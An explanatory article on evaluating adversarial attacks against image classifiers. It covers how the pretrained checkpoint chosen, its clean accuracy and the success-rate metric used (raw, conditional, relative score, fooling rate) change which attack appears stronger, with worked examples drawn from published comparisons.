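# Pretrained checkpoints in adversarial attack evaluation: how the choice of model and its clean accuracy affect which attack looks stronger

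## Borrowed models in attack research

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. The input is usually a photograph. An altered picture of a dog, for example, still looks like the same dog to a person, but an image classifier assigns it to another class. Methods for making such inputs are called adversarial attacks. Researchers test new attacks by running them against trained models and reporting how often the models fail.

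Most attack researchers download a checkpoint, a specific file of trained weights, from a public collection instead of training a model themselves. Their papers usually name the architecture, such as ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier with 50 layers. Many checkpoints can share that name, and they differ in clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Two papers can therefore both report attacks on "ResNet-50" that were run on different models.

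### How an attacker finds an adversarial example

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) formally defines a successful adversarial perturbation. Given an input x with correct label y and a classifier f that outputs one score for each class, a change δ to the input is successful if it lies within a permitted set and the highest-scoring class for x + δ is no longer y. The permitted set normally contains every change whose size, measured in a stated norm, is at most ε, the perturbation budget. This budget caps the change to any single pixel value under the ℓ∞ norm and the Euclidean length of the whole change under the ℓ2 norm.

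Image files usually store each colour value as an integer from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attack change each value by at most 8. Budgets vary between papers. On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Croce and colleagues allow 4/255. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) allow 8/255 in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, and Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) allow 16/255 in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*.

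To find a perturbation inside the budget, most attackers turn the training procedure around. Training lowers a loss, L(f(x), y), which is large when the classifier's output is far from the correct label, by adjusting the weights. The attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the same loss by adjusting the image. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step in that direction:

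x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

The formula keeps only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full budget, ε. If ε is 8/255, a stored value of 100 becomes 108 or 92.

One step is crude, since the direction that raises the loss at the original image may not be the right one a little further along. The iterated form, I-FGSM, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

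xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) ), starting from x₀ = x

Here α is the step size, often the budget divided by the number of steps, and Π clips the result to within ε of the original image. Projected gradient descent (PGD), probably the best-known attack, uses essentially the same loop. Li and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the initial perturbation is zero (I-FGSM) or random (PGD).

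Such an attack can prove that a model fails on an input, but not that the model is robust there, because a better search might have found a perturbation that works. Robust accuracy would ideally be the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Croce and colleagues note that this is generally intractable to compute exactly, so researchers report the share that survives a particular attack, which is an upper bound. Too few iterations or a badly chosen step size will make the model look more robust than it is. Any reported figure therefore depends on both the attack and the model, so a fair comparison of two attacks has to use the same model.

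### White-box and transfer attacks

Both formulas use the gradient of f, and computing it requires the model's weights. A white-box attack uses the weights and gradients of the model it is meant to fool. Attackers without this access can query the model and work from its scores or labels. They can also mount a transfer attack, in which they compute the adversarial example on a source model they do have (also called a "surrogate" or "substitute") and then try it on the target model (the "victim"). This often works because inputs that fool one network tend to fool others. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker knows what data the target was trained on but nothing else about it.

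The attack that is stronger against the model used to compute the adversarial examples can be weaker against other models. Wang and colleagues computed adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 from 1,000 ImageNet-style images, using ten steps for the iterated attacks, and tested them on that network and others. Against the ResNet-50, the iterated attack I-FGSM succeeded on 99.6% of images and the single-step FGSM on 49.2%. Against VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the order reversed, with I-FGSM succeeding on 36.5% and FGSM on 54.6%. FGSM also had the higher success rate on the six other ordinarily trained targets. Calling either attack stronger therefore means little without saying which model supplied the gradients and which model was attacked.

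### What the public collections hold

A model zoo is a public collection of checkpoints with code for loading them. Three recur in this literature.

The first is torchvision, PyTorch's image library. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* lists its models for image classification, segmentation, object detection, keypoint detection, video classification and optical flow. The ImageNet classifiers range from AlexNet, at 56.5% clean accuracy, to a large vision transformer, at 88.6%.

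A second library, timm, which Ross Wightman started in 2019, focuses on image models and often has many sets of weights for the same network. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosts the weights, with a card describing each set.

RobustBench has the narrower purpose of collecting models trained to resist attack, mostly by adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data. Croce and colleagues described a zoo of more than 80 models, the largest group for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The project's public ranking has since grown. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 adversarially trained models across the ranking's four main tracks.

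One obvious reason to borrow a model is the computation needed to train one. The better of torchvision's two ResNet-50 files took 600 passes over the training data on eight graphics processors, according to PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision's Latest Primitives* (2021). According to the same article, final accuracy also varies with random initialisation and other chance effects, so the standard practice is to judge a change to the training over three to five runs. Li and colleagues tested attacks on ten main networks, which they took from timm rather than training them from scratch. They observe that most earlier transfer attacks also used off-the-shelf models as sources.

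Borrowing also has a scientific justification, because if two groups attack the same checkpoint, a difference in their results cannot come from the weights. Croce and colleagues built their model zoo partly for this purpose, as a testbed for new attacks. Checkpoints for defences were often already public, but small variations in architecture and custom input normalisation made them slow to get running in one framework. With the zoo, a researcher can load a model in two lines of code.

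When researchers share too few models, though, an attack tuned on a well-known checkpoint may look stronger than others partly because of that checkpoint. When Croce and colleagues wrote, researchers commonly tested new ℓ∞ attacks on just two publicly available defences, one by Madry and colleagues and one by Zhang and colleagues. Croce and colleagues considered two models per dataset too few, and suspected that some attacks had already overfitted to those defences after so many evaluations.

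### One architecture name, many weight files

Shared weights help only if readers can identify them. The architecture's name is not enough, because an architecture specifies only the layers and how they connect. The weights come from the training recipe, which covers the data, augmentation, loss, schedule and random seed.

The clearest case is torchvision's ResNet-50. PyTorch's *resnet50* documents two ImageNet weight files for it that have the same number of parameters and require the same amount of computation per image, but differ in clean accuracy by almost five percentage points.

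| | `IMAGENET1K_V1` | `IMAGENET1K_V2` |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 76.13% | 80.858% |
| Parameters | 25,557,032 | 25,557,032 |
| Passes over the training data | 90 | 600 |
| Images per training step | 256 | 1,024 |
| Learning rate | cut tenfold every 30 passes | short warm-up, then cosine decay |
| Augmentation | random crops and flips | also TrivialAugment, random erasing, mixup, CutMix and repeated augmentation |
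| Label smoothing | none | 0.1 |
| Weight averaging during training | no | yes |
| Training crop, in pixels | 224 | 176 |
| Resize before the test crop | 256 | 232 |

Several entries in the right-hand column change both the network's accuracy and the outputs it learns to produce. Label smoothing trains the model towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class. Mixup blends pairs of images along with their labels, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another. According to PyTorch's step-by-step account, the largest single gain, 1.8 points, came with longer training, but this overstates the effect of length alone because the stronger augmentation is what makes long training useful. Another 0.22 points came from resizing test images differently, without changing the weights.

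The two files are different functions, so they produce different gradients for the same photograph, and FGSM will generally produce different perturbations. Without any attack, the older file misclassifies 23.9% of test images and the newer one 19.1%, so the older file makes about a quarter more errors (own arithmetic).

A researcher can easily end up with either file. In PyTorch's loading code, the old instruction `pretrained=True` fetches the first and the newer `DEFAULT` fetches the second, with a warning that the default may change in later versions. "We used the pretrained ResNet-50 from torchvision" describes both accurately. The library also has 8-bit compressed versions of the two, with accuracies of 75.9% and 80.3%. Bunzel, who needed a normal accuracy to compare with that of each robust model, had to specify that his ImageNet references came from the first generation of files.

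Some other torchvision models also have checkpoints that differ widely in clean accuracy, as ResNet-50 does, but this is not typical. The two checkpoints for MobileNetV2, a small network meant for phones, differ by only 0.3 points. The four for RegNetY-16GF, a larger convolutional network, range from 80.4% to 86.0%.

The name covers even more files in timm. The comparison table in Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.a1_in1k* lists 18 for the plain ResNet-50 (own count), each with a suffix for its training recipe. At the usual input size of 224 pixels, their accuracy ranges from 76.13% to 81.18%. The least accurate is labelled as torchvision's and matches the accuracy of torchvision's first file, and another entry matches that of its second, so a different zoo does not guarantee different weights. The most accurate was trained on other images before its final training on ImageNet. Many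 of the files in between are within a percentage point of each other, but they are not interchangeable for an attacker because their recipes differ.

Even the exact weights file does not fully determine a model's clean accuracy. The `a1` weights score 80.38% on 224-pixel images and 81.22% on 288-pixel ones, so a description of the model should include how the input was prepared. The name "ResNet-50" is also slightly ambiguous. PyTorch notes that its version, sometimes labelled v1.5, halves the image resolution at a different layer within some blocks than the original design did. NVIDIA's *ResNet50 pretrained weights (PyTorch, AMP, ImageNet)* reports that this change improves accuracy by about half a point.

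Current papers do not always close these gaps. In their evaluation settings, Wang and colleagues identify the normally trained models by architecture. Li and colleagues also say that theirs came from timm, which narrows the search to that collection. Both groups have released their code, and a reader who needs the exact checkpoint file has to look there.

### Three roles for a checkpoint

How much the choice of checkpoint matters depends on how it is used. In a white-box attack, the target checkpoint provides the gradients, and its predictions determine whether the attack succeeds. Replacing it changes both the perturbations and the test, and researchers cannot separate the two effects using only the final success rate.

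In a transfer attack, the source model only supplies gradients. Its mistakes on clean images do not count towards the result, which depends on another model's predictions. Perturbations from a source with higher clean accuracy might transfer better or worse, and it takes experiments to find out which.

A transfer attack doesn't use the target model's gradients, so changing the target checkpoint changes only the model's predictions, not the perturbed images. The target's clean accuracy can directly affect the result, because a model that misclassifies many unmodified photographs will also misclassify many perturbed ones, whatever the attacker did.

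One checkpoint can have more than one of these roles in the same table. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the ResNet-50 was the white-box target in one column and the source for all the others. A different ResNet-50 checkpoint could therefore have changed every column, whereas a different VGG-16 checkpoint could have changed only the VGG-16 column.

A different checkpoint under the same name can change the reported success rates without changing the ranking of the attacks. For example, if a more fragile model raises the success of every attack by ten points, the ranking stays the same. The order of two attacks changes only when the new checkpoint raises the weaker attack's success, relative to the stronger one's, by more than the original gap between them.

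The gap between attacks is sometimes very small. On the CIFAR-10 model of Madry and colleagues, one of the two long-standing test models, Croce and colleagues found that the best and second-best attacks differed by 0.03 percentage points of robust accuracy, or three of the 10,000 test images, and the second and third by 0.04. It would take a far larger disturbance to reverse the 50-point difference between I-FGSM and FGSM on Wang and colleagues' ResNet-50 (again in white-box use).

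## How clean accuracy enters a success rate

Suppose a classifier mislabels 300 of 1,000 test photographs before any attack. If an attack counts as successful whenever the classifier mislabels the perturbed photograph, an attack that changes nothing has a 30% success rate. In *SoK*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) present this definition of success as the one in current use and object that it "rewards attacking already poorly performing models".

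### Raw and conditional success rates

The clean error, e, is one minus the target model's clean accuracy. The raw success rate, r, is the share of all attacked images that the target misclassifies after the attack. The conditional success rate, a, is the same share calculated only over images that the target classified correctly before the attack.

If all the initial errors remain errors, they contribute e to the raw rate. The attack then adds a fraction a of the other images, whose share is 1 − e:

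r = e + (1 − e) · a

Rearranging gives the conditional rate:

a = (r − e) / (1 − e)

If a hypothetical attack, X, leaves the classifier above with 860 errors in 1,000 images, its raw rate is 86%. The classifier made 300 of those errors before the attack, so X changed 560 of the 700 correct predictions to wrong ones, and its conditional rate is 80%.

A perturbation can happen to push an initially misclassified image into the right class. If this happens to a share h of the initial errors, the formula underestimates the conditional rate by e · h / (1 − e), so in general it gives a lower bound. With a clean error of 30% and a tenth of those errors corrected, the estimate is 4.3 percentage points too low. Such corrections should be rare in a white-box attack, which raises the target's own loss, and are plausibly more common in a transfer attack. Researchers who have the prediction for every image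 can count the conditional rate directly, so the formula is mainly useful to readers of a published table, who have at most r and e.

Wang and colleagues still use the raw rate, dividing the number of misclassified adversarial images by the number of adversarial images, whether or not the target classified the originals correctly. Very different attacks have nearly the same success rate against one of their targets, an adversarially trained model labeled AT. VMI-FGSM, which adds momentum and gradients from nearby points to the iterated attack I-FGSM, succeeded almost twice as often as I-FGSM against VGG-16. Against AT, VMI-FGSM succeeded on 41.9% of images and I-FGSM on 39.7%. ADA, which trains a network to generate perturbations, reached 38.4%.

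A high clean error would explain this pattern. If AT misclassified 38% of the unmodified images (an assumed figure), the conditional rates would be 2.7% for I-FGSM and 6.3% for VMI-FGSM. VMI-FGSM would then be more than twice as effective as I-FGSM, even though their raw rates are almost the same.

Wang and colleagues' results for targeted attacks fit this explanation. A targeted attack succeeds only if the target model assigns the image to a class chosen in advance. A clean error seldom lands in that class, so clean errors add almost nothing to the success count. The targeted attack Everywhere succeeded on 99.8% of images against the ResNet-50 that supplied its gradients and on 0.2% against AT. This is only supporting evidence, because targeted attacks are harder to transfer in any case.

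### When the correction changes which attack looks stronger

Now suppose another paper tests attack Y on a checkpoint with 80% clean accuracy and reports a raw rate of 85%. Attack X has a higher raw rate than Y but a lower conditional rate.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy of the target | 70% | 80% |
| Errors before the attack, per 1,000 images | 300 | 200 |
| Errors added by the attack | 560 | 650 |
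| Raw success rate | 86% | 85% |
| Conditional success rate | 80% | 81.25% |

How far clean error can distort a comparison depends on how strong the attacks are. The first formula can also be written as

1 − r = (1 − e) · (1 − a)

Accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correct predictions that survive the attack. If the conditional success rate a stays fixed, each extra percentage point of clean error therefore raises the raw success rate by 1 − a points, which is 0.8 points when a is 20% but only 0.05 points when a is 95%.

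Torchvision's two ResNet-50 checkpoints differ in clean accuracy, so an attack with a conditional rate of 20% on both would have raw rates of 39.1% on the older one and 35.3% on the newer one. At a conditional rate of 95%, the raw rates would be 96.2% and 96.0% (own arithmetic). The effect is therefore largest for weak attacks, including many transfer attacks on unfamiliar architectures. It can also matter when comparing strong attacks, because their rates often differ only slightly, as with X and Y.

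This kind of reversal requires two different targets. On one checkpoint and one set of images, e is the same for every attack and a increases linearly with r, so the attack with the higher raw rate also has the higher corrected rate. The correction does widen the relative differences between attacks. With a clean error of 30%, raw rates of 40% and 44% become 14.3% and 20%, so the stronger attack's relative lead grows from 10% to 40%.

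This rule can fail slightly when conditional rates are counted directly. If one attack happens to correct more of the model's initial errors than another, its raw rate understates its success by more. The two attacks can then rank differently by conditional rate, but only if their raw rates differ by less than the difference in corrected errors as a share of all images.

The ranking of attacks by their average over several models can change even when their ranking on each model stays the same. As an example, two more invented attacks, P and Q, target two models with clean accuracies of 60% and 95%.

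| Clean accuracy of the target | P, conditional | Q, conditional | P, raw | Q, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 60% | 94% | 76% |
| 95% | 50% | 75% | 52.5% | 76.3% |
| Average | 70.0% | 67.5% | 73.3% | 76.1% |

By both measures, P is stronger on the inaccurate model and Q on the accurate one, but P has the higher average conditional rate and Q the higher average raw rate. The rankings differ because the raw rate is the conditional rate multiplied by the model's clean accuracy. This reduces P's lead on the inaccurate model from 30 points to 18, but Q's lead on the accurate model only from 25 points to 23.75.

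Both averages are valid. The conditional average gives each model equal weight. If we instead pool the images, with 1,000 per model, the models classify 1,550 of the 2,000 correctly before the attack. P breaks 65.5% of those correct predictions and Q breaks 69.2%, so Q ranks higher, as it does in the raw averages. A paper that ranks attacks by an average over models should say how it weighted the models and ideally report the results for each one.

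### The relative performance score

Fenaux and Kerschbaum propose a different correction, the relative performance score:

score = r² − e²

The score lies between −1 and 1, and is negative if the target makes fewer errors on the attacked images than on clean ones. Its designers considered the simpler difference, r − e, but believe the squared version reflects the trade-offs of attack and defence more fairly.

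One advantage of squaring is that it scores a perfect attack, which makes the target wrong on every image, more evenly across targets. The plain difference for such an attack is 1 − e, or 0.70 for a target with 70% clean accuracy and 0.95 for a target with 95%. The attack scores lower on the less accurate target even though it could not have done better. The squared scores are much closer, at 0.91 and 0.998. The conditional rate is 100% in both cases.

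For weak attacks the squares overcorrect. The table compares the measures when the attack has the same conditional rate on both targets.

| Conditional rate | Clean accuracy of the target | r | r − e | r² − e² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 44% | 0.14 | 0.104 |
| 20% | 95% | 24% | 0.19 | 0.055 |
| 90% | 70% | 93% | 0.63 | 0.775 |
| 90% | 95% | 90.5% | 0.855 | 0.817 |

An attack that breaks a fifth of the correct predictions gets nearly twice the score on the less accurate target, which is the distortion that the score was meant to remove. This happens because the score equals (r − e) · (r + e). As clean error rises, r − e falls and r + e rises, and for a weak attack the rise has the larger effect. For a given conditional rate a, the score is highest on a target whose clean accuracy is 1 / (2 − a), which is 56% for a conditional rate of 20% and 91% for a rate of 90%. Of the two targets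 in the table, the less accurate one gives the higher score whenever the conditional rate is below about 79% (own arithmetic).

The score puts X and Y in the same order as the conditional rate, at 0.650 and 0.683. On a single checkpoint and image set it cannot change the order, because it rises with r. Problems arise when scores from different targets are compared, as Fenaux and Kerschbaum did for some of the published attacks they surveyed. The conditional rate seems better for that purpose. It uses the same two numbers and, unlike the score, has a plain meaning as the share of correct predictions the attack breaks.

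### Which images to attack

Researchers can exclude clean errors before the attack instead of correcting the rate afterwards. The simplest way is to attack each target using only the images it classifies correctly. The raw rate then equals the conditional rate, but each target has its own set of images. To keep a common set, transfer studies usually select images that the source models, or all the models, classify correctly.

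**Images that the source classifies correctly.** *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used 5,000 ImageNet validation images that all seven of its source models classified correctly, and tested 18 targets. Eleven targets were not source models, so they could misclassify some of the images even before the attack.

They would probably misclassify fewer than usual, because image classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained variants of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changing settings such as the optimiser, the learning rate or the architecture. The networks averaged 69% clean accuracy. Their agreement on which images they got right was around 0.7, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This implies that one such network misclassifies only about 9%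 of the images that another gets right, compared with 31% of all images (own arithmetic).

Anyone applying the formula to a published table needs the clean error on the attacked images, but a model card usually gives the figure for the whole validation set. Suppose an attack has a raw rate of 35% on images filtered by a source model, like those of Meding and colleagues. Using the 31% clean error from the whole validation set would give a conditional rate of about 6%, while using the 9% error on the attacked images would give about 28%.

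**Images that every model classifies correctly.** Li and colleagues attacked 5,000 images that all of their victim models classified correctly, so e is zero for every target and the raw and conditional rates are equal. The selected images are also easier to classify than the full set, and how much easier depends on which models were used.

*Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) applied the same rule to seven models and kept 19,025 images, about 38% of the ImageNet validation set. The share kept cannot exceed the clean accuracy of the least accurate model. One of the seven was AlexNet, whose torchvision checkpoint has 56.5% clean accuracy. If the paper's ResNet-50 had the 76.1% accuracy of torchvision's older checkpoint, half of the images it classified correctly were excluded because at least one other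 model misclassified them (own arithmetic). Adding one old network to a comparison can therefore change which images are used to attack the modern ones.

The images that a network classifies correctly are not a random sample, because networks tend to get the same images right. For 13 of the networks that Meding and colleagues tested, 48.2% of the validation images were correct for every network and 14.3% were wrong for every network. If the networks had made their errors independently, fewer than 1% of images would have been correct for all 13 (own arithmetic). The pattern held across 11 very different models, including a vision transformer and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which shared 46.0% of images as easy, though this count seems to allow one model to disagree. When people saw an image that the networks always got right beside one that they always got wrong, they picked the easier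 image 81% of the time. These percentages come from models from 2021 and earlier, and Meding and colleagues note that they change with the accuracy of the networks.

Images that are easy to classify are probably also harder to attack. Ozbulak and colleagues ran three attacks, at a large budget of 38/255, on every image in their filtered set. The attacks transferred more often when the model's second choice of class was close to its first, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.58. If at least one model gets an image wrong, other models' top two choices are likely to be close for that image too. Removing such images should therefore lower the success rates, but this is an inference, because Ozbulak and colleagues measured the correlations only among the images that remained after filtering.

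The filter may also affect the ranking. For example, if attack P succeeded on 95% of borderline images and 30% of easy ones, and attack Q on 70% and 45%, P would win on an equal mixture, by 62.5% to 57.5%, but Q would win if only the easy images remained. The result for the mixture can't be calculated from a study that attacked only the easy images.

Even when papers filter images by the same rule, the success rate depends partly on which images are drawn. Ozbulak and colleagues drew 1,000 images at random from their filtered set 10,000 times, and transfer success differed by up to 12.5 percentage points between the lowest and highest draws. Ordinary sampling error would produce a gap of about that size between the extremes of 10,000 draws when the success rate is near 50%. Two independent draws would usually differ by less than 4.5 points (own arithmetic). Many published differences between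 attacks are smaller than that, so comparisons should at least use the same images for every attack.

Requiring all models to be correct also makes a benchmark awkward to extend, because every new target could disqualify some of the images, which would mean running the old attacks again. Li and colleagues give this as their reason for reporting the victims' accuracy on adversarial examples instead of a success rate. This makes it easier to add a model, but the accuracy then includes the new model's clean errors. Suppose a new model misclassifies 5% of the 5,000 original images. An attack with a conditional success rate of 20% would leave it with 76% accuracy, compared with 80% for an equally vulnerable model from the original set.

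### The fooling rate

Yu and colleagues use a different denominator. They count the adversarial images that fool the source model (P) and how many of those also fool the target model (Q), and define the fooling rate as Q / P. This rate measures how often successful perturbations transfer, and it excludes every image on which the attack failed against its own source.

An attack can therefore have a high fooling rate while producing few examples that transfer. If it fools the source model on 10 of 100 images and nine of those transfer, its fooling rate is 90%. An attack that fools the source model on all 100 images and transfers on 60 has a fooling rate of only 60%, even though it produces 60 transferable examples instead of nine.

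The real differences are much smaller, but they can matter in a close comparison. With ResNet-50 as the source, most of the attacks that Yu and colleagues tested fooled it on more than 99% of images. The exception was IR, which discourages parts of a perturbation from depending on one another and fooled the source on 92.84%. Against VGG-16, the fooling rate, which counts only images that fooled the source, was 66.34% for IR and 61.96% for the momentum attack MI-FGSM. As a share of all images, however, IR fooled both models on 61.6% and MI-FGSM on 61.9% (own arithmetic). The fooling rate doesn't show which attack had the higher overall success against VGG-16, because it leaves out the images that failed against the source. IR stays ahead if more than about 5% of its failures against the source fooled VGG-16, which is quite possible. Against DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, IR leads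 by enough that the choice of denominator doesn't change the ranking.

The fooling rate, too, includes the target's clean errors. Yu and colleagues found high rates against spiking neural networks, whose units send discrete pulses, and concluded that these networks are not very robust. They may be right, but any original photographs that the networks misclassified would also have raised the rates. To separate the two explanations, one would need each network's clean error on the same images.

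### Equal clean accuracy, unequal difficulty

All of these corrections account for errors the target made before the attack, but not for how hard its remaining predictions were to break. Suppose one attack has a conditional success rate of 50% on one checkpoint, a second attack has 60% on another, and both checkpoints have 80% clean accuracy. Clean errors don't explain the gap, but the second attack may still have the higher rate because its target was easier to break.

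Two checkpoints of the same architecture can have different attack success rates even when their clean accuracy is nearly the same. In results collected by Fenaux and Kerschbaum, the white-box attack A³ had raw success rates of 39.3% and 45.2% on two defended WideResNet-28-10 checkpoints from RobustBench, whose clean errors were 12.7% and 12.9%. The conditional rates, which count only images the model classified correctly before the attack, are 30.5% and 37.1% (own arithmetic), so the gap is slightly wider after the correction.

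Wang and colleagues report that torchvision's updated ResNet weights are more robust, and recommend that researchers use them. An attack's raw success rate could therefore be lower on the newer ResNet-50 checkpoint both because the model misclassifies fewer clean images and because its correct predictions are harder to change. Subtracting the clean error removes only the first effect. To measure the second, researchers have to run the same attack on both checkpoints.

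## Comparing results across published papers

Comparing published success rates is easier than rerunning another group's attack, which takes working code and computing time. Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared published rates for attacks on image classifiers. They gathered 83 papers, focusing on 2022 and later, and kept 20 for their quality and relevance. Their comparisons use numbers from 9 of those 20, by this report's count.

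They used only the results that each attack's designers had reported, and compared attacks only within one dataset. If two papers used models from the same public provider, they compared the results on those models. Otherwise, they compared results on models of the same architecture and also considered the models' clean accuracies. When a paper gave no clean accuracy, they took one from another paper and printed it in italics as a warning.

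They often had to fall back on the later steps. Four of the nine papers gave no clean accuracy for any target (own count). Only the two that introduced the attacks A³ and ACG used an existing evaluation framework, and both used RobustBench, so their results can be compared checkpoint by checkpoint. For ImageNet, the survey mostly had to match models by architecture.

### Two attacks without a common target

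Three of the survey's ImageNet attacks are transfer attacks that work quite differently. *LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) continues training a ResNet-50 for a few more passes over the data at a high learning rate, saving its weights several times per pass. Each attack step then uses the gradient of a different saved copy. BIA, from *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), trains a separate network to perturb images, so each new image needs only one pass through that network. ATA, designed for vision transformers, may change at most 1,024 pixels but can change those completely.

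The table gives the success rates, in per cent, as they appear in the survey.

| Target | ATA | LGV | BIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.31 | – | 95.56 |
| DenseNet-121 | 64.17 | – | 96.02 |
| VGG-16 | 87.46 | – | – |
| ResNet-152 | – | 89.6 | 94.15 |
| VGG-19 | – | 82.2 | 95.91 |
| Inception-v3 | – | 45.4 | 85.76 |
| Average | 79.65 | 72.4 | 93.48 |

ATA's average is seven points higher than LGV's, but no row contains both attacks. LGV's average includes Inception-v3, which was also the hardest of these targets for BIA.

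ATA's lead over LGV disappears when both are compared with BIA, which has results for five of the six targets. ATA trails BIA by an average of 20.1 points on the two models they share, and LGV trails BIA by an average of 19.5 points on the three they share (own arithmetic).

That doesn't establish that LGV is the stronger attack, because the ranking depends on which BIA results we use. The survey has no BIA result for VGG-16, but Zhang and colleagues report that the BIA variant used for most of the survey's column left VGG-16 with 3.17% accuracy, a success rate of 96.83%. Including this result reduces ATA's average shortfall to 16.5 points and puts ATA three points ahead of LGV. However, the survey's figure for Inception-v3 comes from a second variant. If we use the first variant throughout, BIA's success rate on Inception-v3 is only 73.49%, LGV's average shortfall falls to 15.5 points, and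 LGV leads by one point (own arithmetic).

LGV's average also depends on which techniques and targets it includes. The survey's 72.4% is for LGV combined with momentum and random transformations of the input. On the same three targets, LGV alone averages 59.5%. Gubri and colleagues tested eight targets, and the combined attack averages 81.6% over those, above ATA's 79.65% (own arithmetic).

The attacks also had different perturbation limits. BIA could change every pixel value by up to 10 on the 0–255 scale. ATA could change about 2% of the pixels in a 224-by-224 image (by my calculation), each by any amount. These limits use different norms, and there is no way to convert between them that would show which attack had the easier task. Fenaux and Kerschbaum acknowledge that this makes the comparison uneven.

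They suggest three possible reasons for BIA's lead over the other two attacks: a better algorithm, less robust targets, or a different perturbation limit. They think less robust targets are an unlikely cause and suspect a combination of the algorithm and the limit. That is plausible, but the published rates can't confirm it. The attack, its source model, the perturbation limit and the choice of images all change between papers, and the target's weights may change too. There is only one success rate for each attack and architecture, so many ways of dividing the gap among these causes would fit the data equally well. Such comparisons can show that a ranking is unsettled, but not how much of a gap came from the checkpoint.

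Measuring the checkpoint's contribution requires changing only the weights. Gubri and colleagues report such a comparison for the source model. They averaged the weights saved by LGV to make a single ResNet-50, then ran the iterated attack I-FGSM on it. The resulting examples fooled PyTorch's ResNet-50 on 84.9% of images, compared with 45.3% when they ran I-FGSM on an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. This difference of 39.6 percentage points is more than five times the gap between the survey's averages for ATA and LGV.

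### What the original papers report about their models

Gubri and colleagues took their source models, all ResNet-50s, from earlier work and their eight targets, including a ResNet-50, from PyTorch. Fenaux and Kerschbaum list LGV's result on the ResNet-50 target, 97.1%, as a white-box result, but the source and target were different checkpoints of the same architecture, so this was a transfer attack. Ordinary I-FGSM's success rate on that target, 45.3%, shows how much the checkpoints differed. In white-box use, I-FGSM normally succeeds on nearly every image for an undefended model, as it did on the ResNet-50 that Wang and colleagues attacked.

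If the survey had treated this result as a transfer attack, ATA and LGV would have shared a target architecture, ResNet-50. Against it, LGV with the same two additions as in the table succeeded on 96.9% of images, and ATA on 87.31%. But LGV's source model had the same architecture as the target, which probably helped it, so this comparison doesn't settle the ranking either.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum's survey also calculated LGV's relative performance score with clean errors from the BIA paper, which did not apply. Gubri and colleagues had attacked 2,000 images that all eight targets classified correctly, so the clean error was zero for every target. Because the score falls as the assumed clean error rises, the borrowed errors reduced LGV's average from 0.562 to 0.497, below ATA's 0.524 (own arithmetic). However, ATA's score relies on the same borrowed errors. If its designers also excluded images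 that the targets misclassified, its score should be 0.587, which is higher than LGV's corrected 0.562.

Borrowed clean errors distort results most when an attack is weak. LGV's conditional success rate against Inception-v3 was 45.4%. A reader who mistook this for a raw rate and corrected it with the survey's clean error of 23.81% would get 28.3%, which is 17 points too low (own arithmetic). The borrowed figures hardly matter for two other attacks in the survey, MASSA and Pixle, because both succeeded on at least 98% of images against ResNet-50.

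Zhang and colleagues give more detail about their ImageNet models than most. They name torchvision as the provider, list the clean accuracy of every target, and report accuracy under attack on the whole test set. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives a clean error of 23.85% for its "pretrained ResNet-50" but doesn't name a provider in describing its experiments. Gubri and colleagues name PyTorch but give no accuracies. None of these three descriptions, all from 2022, identifies a particular weights file, and neither does Wang and colleagues' 2026 comparison.

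### A³ and ACG on the same checkpoints

Comparing A³ with ACG avoids most of these problems, because both papers tested their attacks on models from RobustBench. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) presents A³, which is designed to use a fixed amount of computation efficiently. It adapts its starting points to each model and stops working on images that seem hard to attack. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (Yamamura, Sato and colleagues, 2022) presents ACG, which combines the current gradient with earlier search directions. If progress stalls, ACG halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far.

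The survey has results for both attacks on twelve CIFAR-10 models, and the table below shows six of them. All figures are in per cent except those in the last column, which are in percentage points. WRN stands for wide ResNet and is followed by the network's depth and width. The last part of each name is the survey's label for the defence.

| Target | Clean error | A³ | ACG | A³'s lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
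| WRN-34-10, TRADES | 15.08 | 46.99 | 47.18 | −0.19 |
| WRN-34-20, Overfitting | 14.66 | 46.67 | 45.69 | 0.98 |
| WRN-34-10, LBGAT | 11.78 | 47.24 | 46.90 | 0.34 |
| WRN-28-10, AWP | 11.75 | 40.02 | 39.70 | 0.32 |
| WRN-70-16, ULAT | 14.71 | 42.92 | 42.45 | 0.47 |
| WRN-70-16, ULAT | 8.90 | 34.22 | 33.70 | 0.52 |
| Average of all twelve | 12.51 | 42.13 | 41.70 | 0.43 |

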